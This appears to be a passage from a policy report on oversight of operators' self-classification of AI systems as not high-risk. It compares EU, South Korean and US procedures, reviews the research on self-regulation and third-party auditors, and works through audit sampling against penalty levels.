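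Suppose police use an unassessed system to rank tip-offs by reliability after a kidnapping. They search the house named in the top-ranked tip-off and arrest someone there. Two weeks later the authority refuses permission. The police have to delete the rankings, but Article 46 does not cover the arrest or anything they found in the house. National courts would decide whether prosecutors can use that evidence. The refusal comes too late to be much of a safeguard for the person arrested, though it discourages police from using the same system again.

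The authority also does not have to share sensitive operational data from police work with other countries, so those countries may know too little to object.

This procedure has probably not been used in practice yet, because nobody needs to be excused from the assessment until the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply. The July 2026 amendments in the Future of Life Institute's copy do not postpone Article 46 itself.

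### Confirmation on request in South Korea

Article 33 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires a company to review in advance whether its system is "high-impact". This depends on the field of use, such as health care, hiring or lending, and on whether the system could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company may then ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification, and the ministry can consult an expert committee.

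Asking is voluntary, so a company with a weak case can rely on its own review instead. The procedure suits an honest company with a hard case, which gets an answer from someone with no stake in the product. Companies would have more reason to ask if a wrong classification were expensive, but the Act as passed capped administrative fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

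### The case for self-determination

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write than a standard because somebody has to settle its content in advance, but it costs less to apply because nobody has to repeat that work for each case. Rules therefore cost less overall when similar cases come up often.

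Unlike the threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a rule, the American "principal basis" test is a standard, and applying it requires knowing how officers use the tool. The agency that runs the tool already knows this, while an outside official would have to ask and then check the answers.

This is a good argument, but it has limits. The operator knows how its staff use a tool but may know very little about the people the tool gets wrong. An outsider can also make the operator hand over what it knows, as the Commission does under Article 52. Judging by Kaplow's analysis, turning common cases into rules could also save effort. Thousands of employers use software to rank applicants, and having each of them interpret a standard is wasteful. The Commission's draft guidelines already cover some common cases with examples, and a regulator that settled the common cases would have to decide only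 the unusual ones.

The second argument is that regulators lack staff. Suppose an official needs ten working days to read a file, test the tool and write a decision, and works 220 days a year. Five officials could then have reviewed all 110 determinations that US agencies reported for 2025, while reviewing all 3,611 uses in the inventories would have taken about 164. A staff shortage is a convincing reason not to review every use, but a weak reason not to review the formal exemptions. However, stricter review of formal exemptions would give agencies another reason to simply label a tool "not high-impact" instead, so the five officials would also need to review a sample of the tools with that label.

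The third argument is about delay. If a hospital has to wait six months for permission to use software that detects sepsis, some patients may die in the meantime. But an outside decision causes this delay only if the operator is barred from using the tool while it waits. Under Article 52, a developer can release its model while it waits for an answer, provided it follows the stricter rules. It then has to maintain some unnecessary safeguards for a few months, which is a nuisance for a large developer and could be serious for a small company with one product.

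Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite defend a middle course in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They propose "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. They also argue that regulators should start with persuasion and keep tougher sanctions for companies that do not cooperate. Applied to exemptions, this approach would let every operator decide at first, and regulators would take that privilege away from operators that misuse it.

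### The case against

An operator that decides its own case saves money or effort by ruling in its own favor. This can sway even an honest operator. When a test is as vague as "principal basis" or "materially influencing", a manager can sincerely settle every doubtful point in a way that lets the project go ahead.

Regulators also hear about one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a harmless tool stays in the high-risk category, its operator notices the burden and complains, as the US Office of Personnel Management did about hiring tools. If a harmful tool leaves the category, the harm falls on people such as rejected applicants, who usually don't know that the tool exists or that anyone made a decision about it. Even a regulator that cares equally about both mistakes will therefore mostly hear that the rules are too strict, and complaints will lead it to correct needless restrictions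 far more often than harmful exemptions.

Research on pollution gives some idea of how self-regulation works with little supervision. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry, improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). Facilities that committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record.

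Neither study is about classification, and emissions are easier to measure than a score's influence on a recruiter. If anything, that difference makes the findings more worrying for AI, because a wrong claim is easier to get away with when it is hard to check.

### Cheaper checks

Regulators have options between approving every exemption themselves and trusting every operator. One of the least demanding is a reviewer from outside the programme that runs the tool, like the privacy office that took part at Homeland Security in 2024. The reviewer might need only a day or two with the file and the manager to catch careless or plainly wrong claims, but an employee may hesitate to block something the organisation's leaders want.

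Hiring an outside reviewer solves this only if the organisation does not control the reviewer's income. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became much more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution. A similar fund for AI reviewers would need a levy on operators, but not a new corps of government inspectors.

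Hungary has proposed a more intrusive version, with EU safety teams working inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), who reports the proposal in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers access necessary but not sufficient. Developers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

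Her proposal is a form of publishing reasons, which adds little work because the operator usually has to write them down anyway. Published reasons are more useful when they are detailed, because an employee or a journalist could contradict a claim such as "officers overruled the tool in 212 of 1,900 cases", but not a bare restatement of the legal test. Publication also needs readers with the time and motive to object, and some facts about police tools or trade secrets have to be left out.

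An expiry date deals with exemptions that become wrong when the software or its use changes. If every exemption lapsed after two years, an authority with 100 of them would process about 50 renewals a year, many of them copies of the previous form with a new date. A duty to report substantial changes, like the one the Commission attaches when it accepts a developer's arguments, avoids pointless renewals but relies on the operator to notice and admit the change. Combining a long expiry period with that duty would probably work better than either alone.

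### A hundred claims, twenty of them wrong

Of these checks, only random audits also measure how often operators are wrong. Suppose companies make 100 exemption claims, 20 of which are wrong, and an authority audits ten at random, always recognising a wrong claim when it sees one. On average, it will find two of the 20 wrong claims, and the other 18 will stand. It will usually find between one and four, but there is a nearly 10% chance that it will find none and perhaps conclude that every claim is correct.

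Ten audits also give only a rough idea of the error rate. If the authority found two wrong claims and knew nothing else, the true number among the 100 could plausibly be from 3 to 54. It would need a larger sample, or several years of results, to narrow that range. It could find more wrong claims by auditing suspicious files, but the results would not show how common wrong claims are.

The audits can still change what companies do if the penalty is high enough. Suppose a wrong claim saves a company €100,000 on safeguards, and a company that gets caught has to pay for them after all. With ten audits, the company has a 90% chance of keeping the €100,000, an average gain of €90,000. Because it has only a 10% chance of paying the penalty, the penalty must exceed €900,000 to outweigh that gain.

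| Claims audited | Wrong claims found, on average | Staff time at ten days each | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 days | More than €900,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 250 days | More than €300,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 days | More than €100,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 1,000 days | None beyond having to comply |

The authority can thus use fewer staff by raising the penalty, but only up to the legal maximum. Under the EU Act, for example, the maximum fine for a small company with a turnover of €10 million would be €300,000. Even if the authority always imposed that fine, auditing one claim in ten would not make a wrong claim unprofitable for the company. The authority would have to audit more than a quarter of the claims.

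It is generous to assume that auditors recognise every wrong claim, since even appliedAI's specialists could not classify many of the systems they examined. If auditors miss three wrong claims in ten, the penalty has to rise to about €1.3 million. It has to rise further if the law punishes only deliberate evasion, as the EU largely does when a company corrects its mistake on time. If auditors caught every wrong claim but could prove intent in only half the cases, the penalty would have to exceed €1.8 million.

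Repeated audits help. If the authority picks a new ten from the same 100 claims every year, it has a 41% chance of discovering a wrong claim within five years. A penalty of about €144,000 would then be enough for a company that saves its €100,000 all at once, for instance by skipping the initial testing. The penalty would have to be higher if the savings recur every year, as they do when a company skips monitoring.

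High penalties could also deter companies from making correct claims, though this effect should be small if audits are accurate. If auditors wrongly reject one correct claim in 20, a €900,000 penalty costs a company with a correct claim €4,500 on average, far less than the €100,000 it saves. A cautious company might still prefer to keep the high-risk label, especially if the test is too vague for it to tell whether its claim is correct.

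For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office may recover the full cost of its work on a non-compliance case from the company responsible. In the example, this would pay for two of the ten audits.

This arithmetic doesn't work well for a US agency, because a fine would only move public money from one account to another. The comparable penalty would be to take away the agency's discretion. For example, if an auditor found that an agency had made several wrong determinations, the agency could need approval from the Office of Management and Budget for its next ones. Getting approval would take time, which is what the agency saves by making a determination.
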